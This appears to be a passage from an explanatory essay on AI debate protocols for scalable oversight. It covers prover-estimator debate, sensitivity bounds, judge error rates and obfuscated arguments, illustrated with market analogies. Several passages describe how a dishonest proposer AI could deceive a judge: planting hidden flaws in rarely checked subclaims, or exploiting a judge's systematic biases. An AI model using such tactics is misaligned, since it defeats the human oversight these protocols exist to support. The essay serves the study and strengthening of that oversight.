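The opponent shouldn't always pick each subclaim with equal probability. Suppose a claim needs a document to be genuine and at least two of three witnesses to be right. The claim could be false because the document is forged or because two witnesses are mistaken. If the opponent picks each of the four subclaims equally often, it catches a forgery only 25 percent of the time. If it picks the document 40 percent of the time and each witness 20 percent, it catches either problem at least 40 percent of the time, and no other choice guarantees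 more. The sensitivity is therefore 2.5. The opponent can work out these probabilities from the structure of the argument, without knowing which subclaim is false or whether any is.

The chances at each level multiply, so with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise that chance to 95 percent. A proposer with a true claim and a suitable argument never loses a run, provided it can answer every subclaim in the argument.

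That last point assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If she wrongly rejected 1 percent of true statements, an honest proposer would fail at least one of the 190 runs about 85 percent of the time. The designers would then need to know her error rate, as with the random checks discussed earlier. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who rate every cheerful-sounding claim as probable. The prover could exploit this, because it writes the subclaims and picks which one the judge sees. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

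### Guarantees and limits of the second protocol

In prover-estimator debate, the first protocol, the estimator's best probabilities depend on the prover's strategy, so the estimator may have to learn new ones if the prover changes. In the second protocol, following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. According to the paper, this should make training much more stable and tractable.

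The newer protocol's other improvement is that it gives the opponent a known chance of exposing a false answer to any particular question. Prover-estimator debate limits how often the prover is wrong on average, so the prover could still be wrong every time on a few rare but important questions.

The paper's proof that no protocol can do substantially better also gives a minimum number of questions for the judge. To be right 95 percent of the time about an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a judge must answer at least 58 questions. The proof assumes that an honest opponent helps the judge and that both can see the whole argument. However they choose questions, there will be some groups of statements that they rarely ask about. If errors in one of those groups could overturn the conclusion, the proposer can put its errors there.

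This limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that every statement at the bottom of the argument poses a different question. If all 99 papers relied on one dataset, a single question about it might settle the matter. The second is that the protocol treats the judge as a black box. Mathematicians have much more powerful ways to check calculations when they can use the internal structure of whatever answers the questions. According to the paper, these methods are unlikely to carry over to people, because one would have to "read the code" of human judgment. The paper suggests that a weaker assumption about judges might still help, or that an opponent might exploit the limits on the proposer's computing power.

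### Probabilities as prices

The judge discussed earlier had to accept or reject a long argument, while the buyer of a mortgage security could lower her offer. The estimator's probabilities give debate some of that flexibility. Just as the buyer offers less for every security without finding out which are rigged, the estimator lowers the probability of each of 100 subclaims by 1 percent without finding the false one.

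The estimator is more like a bookmaker than a buyer. It has to quote odds on every subclaim, and the prover can bet on either side of any of them. A bookmaker breaks even against customers who know no more than he does and loses to one who knows that a race is fixed. For the same reason, a prover whose argument has a flaw it didn't plant earns nothing, while one that planted a hidden flaw earns half a point even against the estimator's best odds. Unlike the estimator, though, a bookmaker can leave a margin in his odds or refuse a bet.

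In both protocols, doubt about an argument counts against the proposer, just as the lemons discount lowers the price honest owners get for used cars. A prover whose true claim depends on 1,000 steps earns 0.001 points instead of 0.063 in the first protocol and loses in the second. If training works as intended, proposers will stop offering such arguments, much as owners of working cars stop trying to sell them.

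But a lemons discount depends on how common lemons are. In the earlier example, one car in five was a lemon and buyers paid $800 instead of $1,000. If only one in 1,000 were a lemon, they would pay $999, and almost every owner of a working car could sell. The debate protocols don't adjust to how common false claims are. In the first, the estimator gets a higher payoff by calling a fragile true claim false, because its payoff depends on beating the prover. Its probability is therefore a good guide to the truth only when the argument is stable. The second applies the same limit on sensitivity even if no proposer has ever lied.

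The losses also fall on different people. When buyers distrust every car, buyers and owners miss sales that would have benefited both. The prover and estimator in a debate have no shared gain to lose, because the estimator receives exactly what the prover loses. Rejecting a true claim hurts whoever needed the answer, and the game's payoffs don't include that loss.

Its size depends on how many true claims have only fragile arguments, which nobody has measured. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, suggested starting with debaters who can see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. Researchers could then measure how often the honest side finds a stable argument.

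A car owner who can't get a fair price can wait for a better-informed buyer, but a debater can't go to another judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for mathematical claims: requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps is then no harder to trust than a short one, and debate can handle claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

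Some claims fit neither category. A program is secure only if none of its functions has a hole, so the claim that it is secure is as fragile as a proof. But deciding whether a function is safe can require judging how an attacker might use it, and a Lean proof would cover only the attacks that someone had thought to specify.
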